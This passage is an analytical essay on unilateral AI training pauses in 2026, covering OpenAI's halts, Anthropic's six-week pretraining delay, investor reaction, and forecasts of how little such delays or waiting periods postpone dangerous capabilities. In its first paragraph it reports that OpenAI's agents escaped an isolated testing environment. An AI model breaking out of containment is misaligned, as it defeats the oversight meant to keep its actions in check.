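By late 2026 two of the companies had halted or delayed some training without waiting for the others. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in August. It did so again in late September, after its agents had again escaped an isolated testing environment, according to a Fortune headline of 26 September 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

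Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei's essay announced several other things, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any company that stops alone will be punished immediately.

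Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a pause it was. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with employee-like access might be able to answer that, but Anthropic has admitted them only since the autumn, and there were none in 2023.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

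The group expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

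A six-month halt by one company in 2023 would probably have held that company back by much more than two weeks. Scaling up the estimate gives a shorter delay. Two to three days is 5 to 7% of six weeks, and the same share of the 184 days from 22 March to 22 September is 9 to 13 days. That ratio does not apply to 2023, when people did the research and progress depended more on the size of the next run. In 2026 AI systems do much of the research, and better algorithms account for most of the gains, so a company can miss one large run and lose little.

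The estimate does support Mowshowitz's narrower point about the letter, that a halt covering only the largest training runs delays progress by less time than the halt lasts. It has no bearing on whether the time was useful. Anthropic wanted six weeks to protect its model from theft, and better security is worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without a pause.

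How much the rest of the world would have gained if one company had paused in 2023 depends on which company was next in line. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and released it to the public in February 2024. If Google alone had paused for six months and the release had slipped by the same amount, it would have come in about August 2024. But Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most tests, in March 2024. Leaving aside GPT-4 Turbo, the public would have waited about one month longer for a model stronger than GPT-4, while Google would have lost six months. If OpenAI alone had paused, and its denials about GPT-5 were accurate, Gemini Ultra would still have come out in February 2024. Delaying all of these releases would have required a joint pause.
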